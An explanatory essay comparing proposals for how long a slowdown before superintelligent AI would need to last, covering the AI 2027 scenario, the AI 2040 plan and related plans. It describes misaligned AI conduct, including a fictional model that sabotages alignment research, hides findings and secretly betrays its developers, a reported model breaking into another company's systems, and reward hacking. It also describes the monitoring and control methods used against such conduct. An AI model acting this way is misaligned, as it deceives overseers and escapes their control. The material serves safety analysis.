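# How Long a Safe Slowdown Before Superhuman AI Would Need to Last

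## What the estimates measure

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI use their AI systems to help build better ones, and many researchers expect this to lead to systems far more capable than people. Many of the same researchers think development should slow or stop before then, because nobody yet knows how to make such a system reliably do what people want. They disagree about how long it would take to learn this. The shortest published estimates are a few months, and one detailed plan allows about ten years. The longest are several decades, and come from people who want humans rather than AI to do most of the safety research.

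These estimates are often answers to different questions, because the people who give them choose different start and end points and count different things in between.

### The basic terms

A slowdown is a deliberate reduction in how fast the most capable AI systems improve. For example, a law that spread one ordinary year of progress over five years would be a slowdown. A pause is a slowdown in which general capabilities stop rising for a time. This would happen if every developer agreed to train nothing stronger than today's best model for two years, even if they kept selling and studying that model.

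Some people who want a slowdown reject a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismisses pausing as infeasible and undesirable but asks the industry to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". Anthropic postponed the first and most expensive stage of training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Its smaller-scale research continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), so the delay is a slowdown at one company rather than a pause.

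Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts at nearly every cognitive task. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* gives the example of an AI that is a better physicist than Einstein and a better strategist than Sun Tzu. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts and scenarios, defines the gap between a superintelligence and the best humans as twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

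Top-expert-level AI is about as good as the best human experts across cognitive work, but not far beyond them. In medicine, it would diagnose as well as the best specialist in each field, while a superintelligence might find cures that no specialist would have thought of. Top-expert-level AI could still produce much more work than human experts. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, suggests that such systems might run more than 30 times faster than people, and a developer could run a great many copies.

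Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Alignment has already failed in practice. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to break into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists this among several incidents in which models circumvented human instructions. OpenAI could see that failure afterwards, but Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading member of the AI Futures Project, worries more about failures that stay hidden. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, he argues that a very capable misaligned system might realise that its aims differ from its developers' and conceal this until it no longer needed to. Ordinary testing would not catch such a system, which is one reason he expects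 alignment to take longer than a series of quick fixes.

Handover is the point at which people let AI systems do nearly all the work of building and aligning their successors and make the main strategic decisions. In a laboratory after handover, AI systems choose the experiments, train the next model, judge whether it is safe and decide when to build the one after that. The staff may still set broad goals, but they can no longer check the work well enough to catch a serious error.

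Lead time is how long the leading developer or country can delay before a rival catches up. A company six months ahead of its nearest competitor can spend up to six months on safety work without falling behind. An agreement that also binds the competitor allows a longer delay, which is why nearly all the longer proposals involve a deal between the United States and China.

An intelligence explosion is very rapid AI progress driven by AI systems that do the research needed to build better ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025) gives a median of about one year from AI that matches the best human programmers to superintelligence, assuming no increase in the computing power used for training. Their later model produces a wider range of outcomes. Using it, Eli Lifland estimated a 30% chance of getting from fully automated coding to superintelligence within one year and a 60% chance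 within three years. A slowdown is meant to lengthen this period in particular, since safety researchers would otherwise have months for work that may take years.

### Four choices behind a figure

An estimate of how long a slowdown must last depends on where it starts counting, which could be from today's systems, from AI that automates AI research, or from top-expert-level AI. Suppose top-expert-level AI is four years away and aligning its successors would then take one year with its help. For the same forecast, counting from today gives five years and counting from top-expert-level AI gives one. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* instead counts the ten years between 2030, when superintelligence would have arrived without a deal, and 2040, when it arrives in the plan.

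By late 2026 AI was speeding up AI research but had not automated it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and found that the company's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). That estimate is shaky. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders also cannot check much of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Amodei holds that current models cannot create their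 successors without people but may soon be able to, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, while thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reads a naive extrapolation of METR's findings as putting it less than a year away. If either is roughly right, a slowdown measured from the automation of AI research would be counted from 2027 or 2028.

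Estimates also depend on their endpoint, which is usually either handover or superintelligence. A plan that ends at handover needs only enough time to make one generation of AI systems trustworthy, preferably systems little more capable than the job requires. Those systems then do the remaining work, which takes further time. Redwood Research counts this separately, as the lead time that AI systems need after the handover, and guesses that a month or so would probably be enough if people had prepared the handover well. A plan that ends at superintelligence has to include this later period, and nobody can say in advance how long it will be. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a commentary on *AI 2040*, puts the handover at around 2040 but adds that the AI systems should then have until 2100 if they need that long to be sure of the next step. Counted from 2026, the same plan could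 last about fourteen years or more than seventy, depending on the endpoint.

If progress runs at a fraction *f* of its usual pace for *T* years, later systems arrive *T*(1 − *f*) years late. Ten years at half pace therefore delays them by five years, the same as a five-year pause. For safety researchers, the difference is that no stronger systems appear during a pause, so an experiment begun in the first year is still about the most capable AI in the fifth. During a slowdown, researchers get stronger systems to study and work with, but they also have to keep those systems safe.

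The formula also assumes that progress returns to its old pace after the slowdown. It might go faster because of compute overhang, the computing power that builds up during a slowdown. Kokotajlo thinks that developers who resumed racing after a deal broke down could have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as when they stopped. In that case, some of the time gained would be lost.

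The last choice, whether a figure refers to calendar time or research time, causes the most confusion. Research time is how long people alone would need to do the same work. The research speed-up is how many times faster research goes with AI help than with people alone. Kokotajlo and Lifland define it as the number of weeks without AI that equal one week with it. When the speed-up stays constant, research time is calendar time multiplied by the speed-up.

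A six-month pause and a ten-year slowdown can be equal on this measure. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that AI as good as the best human AI researchers, and much faster and more numerous, would speed up research by a factor of 25. If a government paused development at that point and put the AI to work on safety for six months, it would get the equivalent of 12.5 years of research at the normal pace. Another government would get the same amount if it acted much earlier, with systems that speed up research by a factor of only 1.25, and slowed development for ten years.

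| | Six-month pause | Ten-year slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 0.5 years | 10 years |
| Research speed-up | 25 | 1.25 |
| Research time | 12.5 years | 12.5 years |

The comparison depends on the speed-up. If the pause brought a speed-up of 5 rather than 25, it would have to last two and a half years to match the slowdown. The figure of 25 is a guess about systems that did not exist when Kokotajlo and Lifland made it, and it rests largely on surveys that asked AI researchers about hypothetical cases. It also describes progress in making AI more capable, and alignment research may speed up by more or by less.

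AI may speed up research much less than its raw speed suggests. Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that AI could make coding about 100 times faster and still estimated an overall speed-up of only 5 times, since experiments take time to run and somebody has to interpret the results and choose what to try next. Something similar seems to be happening at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express, employees with access to the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the company's models improved at about twice the old rate. The two figures cover different periods, and people judge their own productivity badly, but those problems probably don't explain the whole gap.

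Alignment could fare worse than this. Kokotajlo expects that developers will several times have to halt, reassess and perhaps restart a training run with a different design, and faster thinking would not shorten a three-month training run. Redwood Research, by contrast, expects safety work after a handover to gain more from extra thinking, relative to extra computing power, than capabilities work does. If so, abundant AI labour would help safety more than it helps the race. No measurement yet settles this question, and the length of slowdown needed depends heavily on it. Kokotajlo doubts that a decade would be enough for human researchers alone, but finds it plausible that a billion aligned AI systems thinking at 100 times human speed could solve the problem in a few years.

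### Needed, worthwhile and sustainable length

Two people who make all four choices the same way can still misunderstand each other, because "How long should a slowdown last?" combines three questions.

One kind of estimate measures safety, meaning how long it would take before people could trust the AI systems that take over. That depends on how hard alignment is and how much AI can help with it, not on politics. If the work needs twenty years, the estimate should be twenty years, even if no government would wait that long.

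Whether the wait would be worthwhile is a separate question. In the meantime, people die of diseases that better AI might have cured. Astral Codex Ten argues that as alignment work lowers the risk from AI, the risks from other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, add up until further delay does more harm than good. When that happens depends partly on ethics. On a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who already exist, a cure that comes forty years late is a heavy loss. Someone who also counts all future generations will accept a longer wait for a small reduction in the risk of extinction.

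Even a slowdown that is both needed and worthwhile may fail. The most obvious cause would be deal decline, the collapse or serious weakening of an international agreement to slow AI. Countries could also cheat. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that a country that hid 1.5% of its AI chips would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with them. Cheaper technology could also undermine a slowdown, because inspectors could not police every university computer room if dangerous systems could one day be trained there.

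Suppose alignment needs twenty years, the harms of waiting exceed the benefits after fifteen, and an agreement would hold for eight. Any of these numbers could reasonably be given as the answer to how long a slowdown should last. A government given only the first would plan for twenty years and be back in a race in the ninth, perhaps with more computing power on every side. A better plan would be to do as much safety research as possible in the eight years, or to use some of that time to make the agreement last longer.

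Published figures also mix these questions. Astral Codex Ten calls for finishing the main work within "a decade or two" because of limits on how long a deal would last and other disasters that might come first. Neither reason is an estimate of how long alignment takes. Kokotajlo is not sure that ten years would be enough for alignment, and the plan he helped write lets the pause continue indefinitely if alignment is still unsolved.

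## A slowdown of months in the AI 2027 scenario

Kokotajlo had earlier helped write *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which a slowdown of about six months is enough. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that automates AI research during 2027 and is close to superintelligence by the autumn. OpenBrain's main foreign rival is DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company. The story splits into two endings at a vote in October 2027. If OpenBrain keeps racing, people lose control of AI, and if it slows down, they keep control.

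### From the vote to superintelligence

By September 2027 OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies of it run at about 50 times human thinking speed. Its training rewarded success at tasks far more than honesty. Agent-4 now cares about advancing AI research and gaining influence rather than what OpenBrain wants, and plans to build a successor that serves those aims.

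Early signs of this are ambiguous. Agent-3, an older model that monitors Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks, as if they had been using part of their ability to sabotage the work. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated tasks, but the probes also raise false alarms. OpenBrain's safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 until it knows more. The company's leaders hesitate because DeepCent is only two months behind.

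A whistleblower then leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. After a public outcry, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives, which votes 6–4 to slow down.

OpenBrain first locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share, which forces them to coordinate in English messages that weaker models can monitor. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which gives it five times as much expertise. They isolate saved versions of Agent-4 from different weeks and ask each one about its earlier research. The versions contradict one another because they can't agree on a story. The researchers find that Agent-4 has mostly worked out how to interpret the inner workings of AI systems, and has hidden this so that it could align the next model to itself. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and goes back to Agent-3.

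Agent-4's replacement, Safer-1, is less capable but easier to check. It reasons in written English, whereas Agent-4 reasoned in strings of numbers that people could not read. The researchers avoid training Safer-1 to make its reasoning look good, because that could teach it to hide what it is thinking. In their notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland add that OpenBrain paraphrases the reasoning, to stop Safer-1 hiding messages in its choice of words, and has separate copies plan, explain and carry out large tasks. Safer-1 speeds up research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. It is still misaligned, but people would notice if it plotted anything.

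The researchers now experiment by training many versions of the model in different ways and reading each one's reasoning to see what goals it has learned. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is aligned and about as capable as Agent-4 was in October. Safer-3 follows in February and outperforms top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. People can't follow its reasoning, but Safer-2 can, and the researchers are comfortable enough to let Safer-3 design the next model, Safer-4, which is superintelligent by April.

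Handover comes about four months after the vote, and superintelligence about six months after it. It is less clear whether anyone has good grounds to trust Safer-4 in April. AI systems wrote most of the tests and safety arguments, and some people at OpenBrain beg for more time. Safer-4 turns out to be aligned, but OpenBrain has no way of knowing that when it goes ahead.

China plays almost no part in making this slowdown possible. In December it wants both countries to slow down, and diplomats discuss inspections and monitored chips, but neither government trusts the other and they reach no agreement. In February the American president rejects a compromise and chooses to race. The two countries' AI systems negotiate a treaty only in July, after superintelligence has been developed. DeepCent's model is misaligned and secretly agrees to betray China for a share of the resources in space. Both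 countries then start replacing their chips with ones that can run only a jointly designed AI that enforces the treaty.

### What the extra months change

In the racing branch, Agent-4 stays in use and builds Agent-5, which OpenBrain deploys in November 2027. Agent-5 serves Agent-4's aims while appearing to serve OpenBrain's. China, now three months behind, offers major concessions for a pause, but the president refuses because America is winning. Superintelligence arrives in December, the last month in which people have any plausible chance of keeping control.

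The slowdown delays superintelligence by only four months, from December to April. The delay helps because OpenBrain uses it to go back to a weaker model and start again. Before the vote, the chief executive had suggested continuing at nearly full speed while giving Agent-4 more safety training and monitoring it better. That could also have caused some delay, but it would have left a misaligned AI in charge of building its successor.

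Even the slower ending is not entirely happy, because a small committee controls the superintelligence. AI 2027 leaves open whether the committee ever gives up that power. Rodriguez and Cox summarise the two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

The scenario's speed-ups allow a rough estimate of how much research time the six months contain:

| Period | Main model | Research speed-up | Research time |
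|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2027 | Safer-1 | 20 | 5 years |
| January 2028 | Safer-2 | about 70 | 6 years |
| February and March 2028 | Safer-3 | 200 | 33 years |
| Total | | | about 44 years |

The table's figure for October is generous because OpenBrain spends part of that month training Safer-1. The table also assumes that alignment research speeds up as much as AI research in general. The first five years matter more than the total, since that is when the researchers find a training method that works. The figure fits the remark in AI 2027 that hundreds of top human researchers would need many years to do the work alone.

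Kokotajlo doubts that even ten years of unaided human research would be enough, so the problem in *AI 2027* seems easier than he expects the real one to be. People also have to read the experiment reports and argue about what they mean, and they have three months to do that rather than five years.

### Why the interval is so short

The AI Futures Project finished the racing ending first, then went back to the branching point and looked for the most likely way for humans to stay in control. At that point in the story, OpenBrain was two months ahead of DeepCent, so any slowdown without a treaty had to be brief. The six-month figure was not based on an estimate of how long alignment takes.

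OpenBrain uses up its whole lead. By December, DeepCent's AI is about as capable as OpenBrain's, and OpenBrain can continue only because the government has given it more computing power. In November, the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to shut down the AI projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain and sell it most of their computing power. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. American cyberattacks also slow DeepCent, by about 25% in December and 40% in February. By February, OpenBrain's AI speeds up research by a factor of 200 and DeepCent's by a factor of 150.

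This depends on cooperation that might not happen. The heads of the five companies accept token payments and don't sue, in return for a place in the merged project. If even two of them fought the order in court, OpenBrain could lose the months it was trying to gain.

Readable reasoning speeds up the technical work because researchers can see in the model's reasoning when a training method has failed, and then try something else. Without it, they would have to judge by behaviour, which a deceptive model can fake, and they might take years to discover the failure or never discover it.

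### How likely the authors think it is

The racing ending of *AI 2027* seemed most plausible to its authors, and they do not present the slowdown ending as a recommendation. They prefer slowing down to racing, but they reject many of the choices in the slowdown branch and say that it makes optimistic technical assumptions about alignment. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that by July 2026 they were recommending that development take "maybe a decade or so".

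Kokotajlo and Lifland are also unsure that the scenario would reach a vote. They think it very plausible that nobody would catch Agent-4, which is better than people at the kind of work it is sabotaging. They report from conversations with staff at leading AI companies that most don't expect to need a slowdown.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of superintelligence, is more sceptical. Its essay *Thoughts on AI 2027* praises the scenario but calls only the racing ending realistic, and says the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles". That seems a fair description of some steps, such as OpenBrain finding a working training method in about three months in a field that still has no agreed methods.

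*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project's review of its own forecasts, found that measures such as benchmark scores and computing power had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. Continuing at that pace would move the rise from automated coding to superintelligence from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the project put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By August 2026 the project's forecast dates had moved slightly earlier again, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

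If the rise in AI capabilities took two years instead of one, with every step taking twice as long, the six-month slowdown would become a year. OpenBrain would then need a longer lead over China, which is not guaranteed.

*AI 2027* appears to overstate OpenBrain's lead over its American competitors. It assumed they would be three to nine months behind, but *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* puts the real gap between the top companies at zero to two months. In the scenario, the government takes over the competitors' computing power a month after the vote. With a gap that small, one of them might overtake OpenBrain during that month, so the government would have to restrain all of them at once.

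*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), another AI Futures Project scenario, describes a closer race in which two American competitors are only one month behind OpenBrain as 2027 begins. With that lead, a company could slow down on its own for about a month before its rivals caught up, which is less time than OpenBrain needs to build Safer-1 and start using it. The story also departs from the orderly shutdown of Agent-4 in AI 2027.

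### What a scenario can establish

Because *AI 2027* is written month by month, it has to spell out what must happen and in what order. It shows that a short slowdown could work without a treaty if someone caught the misaligned AI before it built a successor, the leader had a weaker model to fall back on, and the government dealt with the domestic competitors before the lead ran out. Readers can examine each condition separately and check some of them in advance, as the smaller gap between American companies shows.

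But a detailed, plausible story can easily seem more likely than it is. Suppose the good ending needs five things to go right: people catch Agent-4, the committee votes to slow down, the companies merge, the new training method works, and alignment carries over to models that people can't read. If each had a 70% chance given the ones before it, all five would happen only about 17% of the time. A short slowdown could also succeed in other ways, so its overall chance of success could be higher.

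The authors have run a four-hour role-playing game more than 30 times, starting from the scenario's April 2027. Players have included AI company researchers and congressional staff. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, most games end with superintelligence, but the AI is aligned in some and misaligned in others, and a few games escalate to a world war. These results aren't probabilities either, since they depend on the players and on what the organisers think AI could do, but they make it hard to treat any one ending as the expected result of a slowdown.

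The six-month figure has a more basic weakness as an estimate of how long alignment takes. The slowdown ending was meant to keep people in control, so alignment had to succeed before DeepCent got too far ahead. Kokotajlo and Lifland admit that this ending was harder to write than the racing one because they were steering a difficult situation towards a good outcome. If finding the right training method took twenty years of research time instead of five, OpenBrain would need a full year at Safer-1's speed, and DeepCent would overtake it within a few months.

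## A ten-year slowdown in AI 2040

OpenBrain has no treaty with China, so its slowdown has to fit within its two-month lead. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, about a year before AI research would have become fully automated. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

The AI Futures Project presents the plan as a recommendation plausible enough to aim for, not as a forecast. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the group puts the chance that governments will do something like it at between 5% and 20%. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the full transcript of his 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo explains that the group recommends a few main policies, such as slowing down and making AI research public, and that most of the rest is its prediction of what would follow.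 The year 2040 therefore seems to be roughly when the group thinks the work would be finished if governments took its advice, rather than a deadline.

### The timetable

The deal limits how much developers can use AI to speed up AI research. Capabilities keep rising, but at roughly the pace of the past two decades. Each country regulates its own companies, and the companies publish how they train their models, so rivals and outside scientists can check what they are doing. Astral Codex Ten adds that both governments raise a common limit on capabilities at the same time.

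The slowdown includes two pauses. The first lasts about six months in 2029, while the two countries set up ways to check each other's data centres. Its length depends on how long that takes, not on how hard alignment is. Kokotajlo thinks a crash programme to build the checking system from scratch would take 6 to 18 months, during which existing data centres might have to stand idle. If companies developed the equipment beforehand, there might be almost no interruption.

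Capabilities then rise slowly to top-expert level by the mid-2030s. Without the deal, developers would have reached that level in 2030, after about a year of very fast progress. The countries pause again at this level and go on to superintelligence only when they are very confident that they can align it. Lifland, who co-wrote the plan, gives about five years to reach top-expert-level AI and about five more to reach superintelligence.

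| Period | Capabilities | Main work | Needed before going further |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029, for about six months | No increase | Setting up verification | Each country can check what the other is training |
| About 2030 to the mid-2030s | Slow rise to top-expert level | Containing AI systems and training them to be honest | High confidence that stronger systems are safe to run |
| Mid-2030s to 2040 | Pause at top-expert level | Using AI to find alignment methods that will hold for superintelligence | Very high confidence in those methods |

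These dates are approximate. The gap between a deal in 2029 and superintelligence in 2040 is closer to eleven years than ten, and Kokotajlo at one point puts the second pause in the late 2030s.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, describes that pause as lasting about ten years, during which the top-expert-level systems work on alignment. He contributed some of the plan's text but is not one of its authors. A ten-year pause starting in the mid-2030s would delay superintelligence to the mid-2040s, but he also dates superintelligence to 2040. AI 2040's figure of about five years is the better one to use because it fits the plan's own timetable.

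People can keep using AI during both pauses. During the second, companies can run more copies of top-expert-level systems and put them in charge of robots. Kokotajlo expects the economy to grow so fast that governments limit growth to one doubling a year, and in the scenario only 8% of Americans still have paid work by 2036–37. Much of the wealth people hope to get from AI would therefore arrive before superintelligence, but the same upheaval could strain the deal when researchers most need it to last.

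### What the alignment work consists of

Developers start by assuming the AI systems can't be trusted. They have systems from different companies monitor one another, while other teams try to get past the monitoring and report the gaps they find. Researchers call this AI control, meaning measures that prevent serious harm even if an AI is misaligned. Kokotajlo thinks control can work up to about human level, because a human expert can still look at a task and say what the AI should have done.

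To pass this stage, the monitoring has to withstand determined attempts to defeat it. Passing builds confidence only that the monitoring can handle the kinds of failure someone has thought to test, and Alexander accepts that none of it would contain a superintelligence.

Kokotajlo expects that once AI systems are under control, researchers will find them still somewhat misaligned, for example because their training sometimes rewarded dishonesty. He cites coding exercises that can't be solved as intended, so an AI can earn its reward only by cheating. Companies already try to remove such exercises, but this isn't their highest priority while they are racing. With several years, they could clean up the training data and change one part of the training at a time to see how the AI's behaviour changes. They could also redesign models from scratch to make their reasoning easier to read.

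Kokotajlo is optimistic that a couple of years of this, with huge investment, would produce AI that understands honesty much as people do and acts on it. He imagines that researchers would find no hidden plotting inside the model and could write a textbook on how its training made it honest. This is a much higher standard than in *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain has three months to find a training method and no one writes such a textbook.

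Even so, he calls the result "non-robustly virtuous". The AI might behave differently in an untested situation, or make a mistake when designing its successor. It would be good enough to do alignment research, but not to build a superintelligence unsupervised.

Under the plan, there would be a great many of these honest, top-expert-level systems by the mid-2030s. Alexander talks of putting tens of billions of researcher-years into alignment. Much of that would go into new mathematics and new kinds of AI that people can understand from the ground up, perhaps not based on neural networks. In the best case, someone could prove that a system will always behave as intended. Alexander would also accept a proof that it is corrigible, meaning it lets people correct it or shut it down.

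If no proof is possible, Kokotajlo suggests a chain of trust. People would come to trust one AI deeply and give it the time and computing power to design a successor that was better in every respect, including alignment. The successor would then do the same. During these years, people also have to decide what values the systems should have and how far the systems should obey governments.

In Alexander's account, people hand over certain final safeguards around 2040, such as control of nuclear weapons, while elected leaders and other governments continue to make policy. The intelligence explosion follows soon afterwards, but he says that timing is only "for narrative flow". If he is right, the timing of the plan's last step isn't based on a real estimate, and the 2040 date given for superintelligence is the date of the handover.

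National regulators decide at each stage whether it is safe to continue, and AI 2040 does not set a fixed test for that decision. Other countries can argue, bargain or threaten if they disagree. According to AI 2040, the plan's most likely failure is that a regulator approves a dangerous AI by mistake. Kokotajlo expects this to be most likely early in the deal, before regulators have much experience and while scientists still understand little about the systems. The years before top-expert-level AI may therefore be riskier than the long pause after it, even though the systems are weaker then.

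### Why about ten years

The ten-year figure does not come from a calculation, but Kokotajlo's guesses about the separate stages give some idea of its origin. He allows six months for the opening pause, a couple of years to make top-expert-level AI honest, and "a few years" for a billion such systems to find a method that holds for superintelligence, which adds up to perhaps six years. The other four would leave room for the halts and restarted training runs he expects along the way.

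Some of the extra time would make up for what Kokotajlo calls safety taxes, the efficiency lost by building AI in a safer way. He supposes that a system with unreadable reasoning, like OpenBrain's Agent-4, might be about five times as efficient as one that reasons in English, so a developer insisting on readable reasoning would need five times the computing power or a much longer training run. In a race, that developer would probably fall behind. In Plan A, computing power keeps growing, and he thinks a year or two of growth could offset even a tenfold loss of efficiency. He doubts that anyone can align a superintelligence while going at maximum speed, because that would leave no room for any such loss.

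The main reason for not taking much longer than ten years is political. AI 2040 expects any deal to become less reliable with time, so it favors going as fast as is safe. Kokotajlo says he would consider a longer pause if he became convinced that countries could keep a deal for decades. He would want something quicker if a ten-year slowdown turned out to require blind trust in China.

The option to extend the pause if alignment is still unsolved in 2040 is an important protection, but it would be hard to use. The countries would have to keep the deal going into an eleventh year, with more chips in the world and perhaps different leaders. An extension would avoid the risk of building superhuman AI before alignment is solved, but it would increase the other risks of pausing.

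Luisa Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo why companies couldn't fix alignment problems as they went along. He dismissed the idea that a few months would be enough, saying "Most things take more than three months." He thinks solving alignment will probably take more than a year, but that it is probably achievable if governments carry out Plan A really well. Even then, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%.

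His overall expectation is bleaker: "No, we are not going to solve these problems in time." That answer is about the world he expects, in which governments probably won't adopt the plan. A deal in 2029 would also come too late to prevent an intelligence explosion from starting, based on his median forecast for when AI research will be automated. He now wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then inviting China to do the same, partly because that could start sooner.

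The authors have also tested the plan in role-playing games. About ten began with the United States and China intending to make a deal like Plan A, and these went much better on average than games that began in a race. Roughly two of the games that began with this intention failed in a similar way. Governments cut the computing power available for AI development but could not see what developers did with the rest. Few people could work with the AI systems, so alignment research made little progress over several years. A new American administration then removed the limits, developers raced to superintelligence, and misaligned AI took over.

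### Plan S

Lifland fears a similar failure from Plan S ("shut it all down"). In the version he and his co-authors find most appealing, developers stop raising capabilities for at least three to five years. They still intend to build top-expert-level AI and later superintelligence, but much more slowly than in Plan A. People can keep using existing models in the meantime. Kokotajlo thinks even today's AI would transform society over the next 20 years about as much as the internet did.

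Lifland considers Plan S a big improvement on racing or on using up a short lead over China. He prefers Plan A mainly because the deal might decline, which he gives a 35–40% chance of happening within five years. If a deal collapsed after three years under Plan A, researchers would have had better AI to help with alignment and would have studied systems closer to the ones that might take over. Governments might also have used the better AI to make better decisions. Under Plan S, researchers would have had three extra years with roughly the AI they started with. If both deals last equally long, he would rather let capabilities rise, provided that people can be highly confident of doing so safely.

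Kokotajlo also guesses that Plan S would be more likely to break down, because better AI could help build technology that makes a deal more stable, such as better ways of checking compliance. But he isn't confident about this, because rapid progress could also unsettle the countries involved. He adds that a country with a hidden AI project might eventually overtake everyone else if they had all stopped. Under Plan A, the open projects could adjust their speed to stay ahead. They couldn't do this by racing, because the hidden project would probably be stealing their results.

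Lifland accepts that the start of Plan S would be simpler and harder to get wrong. In Plan A, regulators are more likely to let capabilities rise too fast and cause a catastrophe. If deals were very unlikely to fail, he would consider the plans close in value and might prefer Plan S. Even then, he would want it to lead to superintelligence within about 30 to 100 years, because pandemics, nuclear war and hidden AI projects would remain dangerous.

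These figures are limits on how long Lifland would wait, not estimates of how long alignment takes. His preferred length would rise from about ten years to several decades if deals became reliable, with no change in his view of alignment, which shows that much of the disagreement is about politics.

### The case for the simpler pause

Critics of Plan A reply that a government could carry out Plan S, which would ban training new AI until there was very strong agreement that it was a good idea. Under Plan A, regulators would have to separate good safety arguments from bad ones every time a company wanted to go further, while under constant pressure to approve. Nobody has worked out how to write rules that do this well. The critics point out that countries have held back human cloning and, to some extent, nuclear power, so a simple ban isn't hopeless. They also think people would need several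 years, rather than a short opening pause, to start treating the training of a new AI as dangerous.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement gives an example of how Plan A could go wrong. In this example, an Indian company publishes a harmless-looking method for making its AI more pleasant to use, and a lenient regulator approves it. Academics suspect that the method also makes the AI more capable, but standard tests don't show this. The American regulator has 200 staff and many unrelated complaints to handle. By the time it raises the matter with India, companies in Europe and America have copied the method. A month later, evidence appears that the method may encourage deception, and the president has to decide whether to risk an international crisis over a disputed test result.

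The commenter doubts that this sort of regulation could slow progress in AI methods by more than a factor of two. In Plan A, developers spread about a year of very fast progress over several years, but a factor of two would stretch it to only two years. Kokotajlo answers such worries by pointing to transparency, since thousands of outside scientists and rival companies would be looking for the same problems. In this story, however, the regulators act too late even though academics notice the problems.

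The commenter would rather destroy the factories and machines that make advanced chips, along with many of the existing chips. If the deal then collapsed, rebuilding everything and training the most advanced AI again might take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to negotiate another deal. This bears on Lifland's main point, because a deal's failure matters less if nobody can start racing straight away.

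Kokotajlo says the idea is plausibly as good as Plan A or better. He worries about a hidden project with about 100,000 chips, which would give a country little advantage in Plan A but might give it a large one in a world with almost no other advanced computing. By 2040, such a project might have made its AI methods 10 or 100 times more efficient and be only a few years from automating AI research. The commenter thinks spies would probably discover the project and its chips would wear out within about five years. Neither has much evidence, and who is right depends on how well countries can hide things from one another.

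Another contributor to the project favours slowing progress mainly by restricting the supply of chips rather than by regulating AI methods, and thinks that in many cases this alone would gain 15 to 30 years. Kokotajlo is sympathetic to limits on chips, partly because they would reduce any compute overhang. But he points out that people can't uninvent a method the way they can shut down a data centre. He also suspects that new methods are more likely than more chips to break existing safety techniques.

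The deepest objection, raised by some critics, is that the tasks AI is good at, or is becoming good at, are not what holds alignment research back. AI might run experiments and write code much faster while good new ideas about how to align a superintelligence remained scarce. In that case, reaching top-expert-level AI would add danger without saving many years. These critics also doubt that dozens of companies would all apply the best safety techniques correctly for years.

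Kokotajlo's hopes depend on top-expert-level AI being able to have such ideas, since by definition it would be about as good as the best human alignment researchers. He reports that people at MIRI expect the plan to fail before anyone can test this. They think someone would approve a system that only seemed aligned and that might then sabotage the alignment research it did in the late 2030s, so five more years of that research would not make a superintelligence any safer.

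## Plans that rely on months to three years

A ten-year slowdown needs a deal that governments may never make. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who later helped write *AI 2040*, asked what people should do with less time. His plans, which include a Plan E despite the title, differ mainly in how much political will there is to reduce the risk from misaligned AI, since more political will gives more lead time.

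| Plan | Who makes time for safety | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, through strong international cooperation | about 10 years |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead for its own developers | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading company, which spends its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company that is otherwise racing | almost none |
| E | Almost nobody | none |

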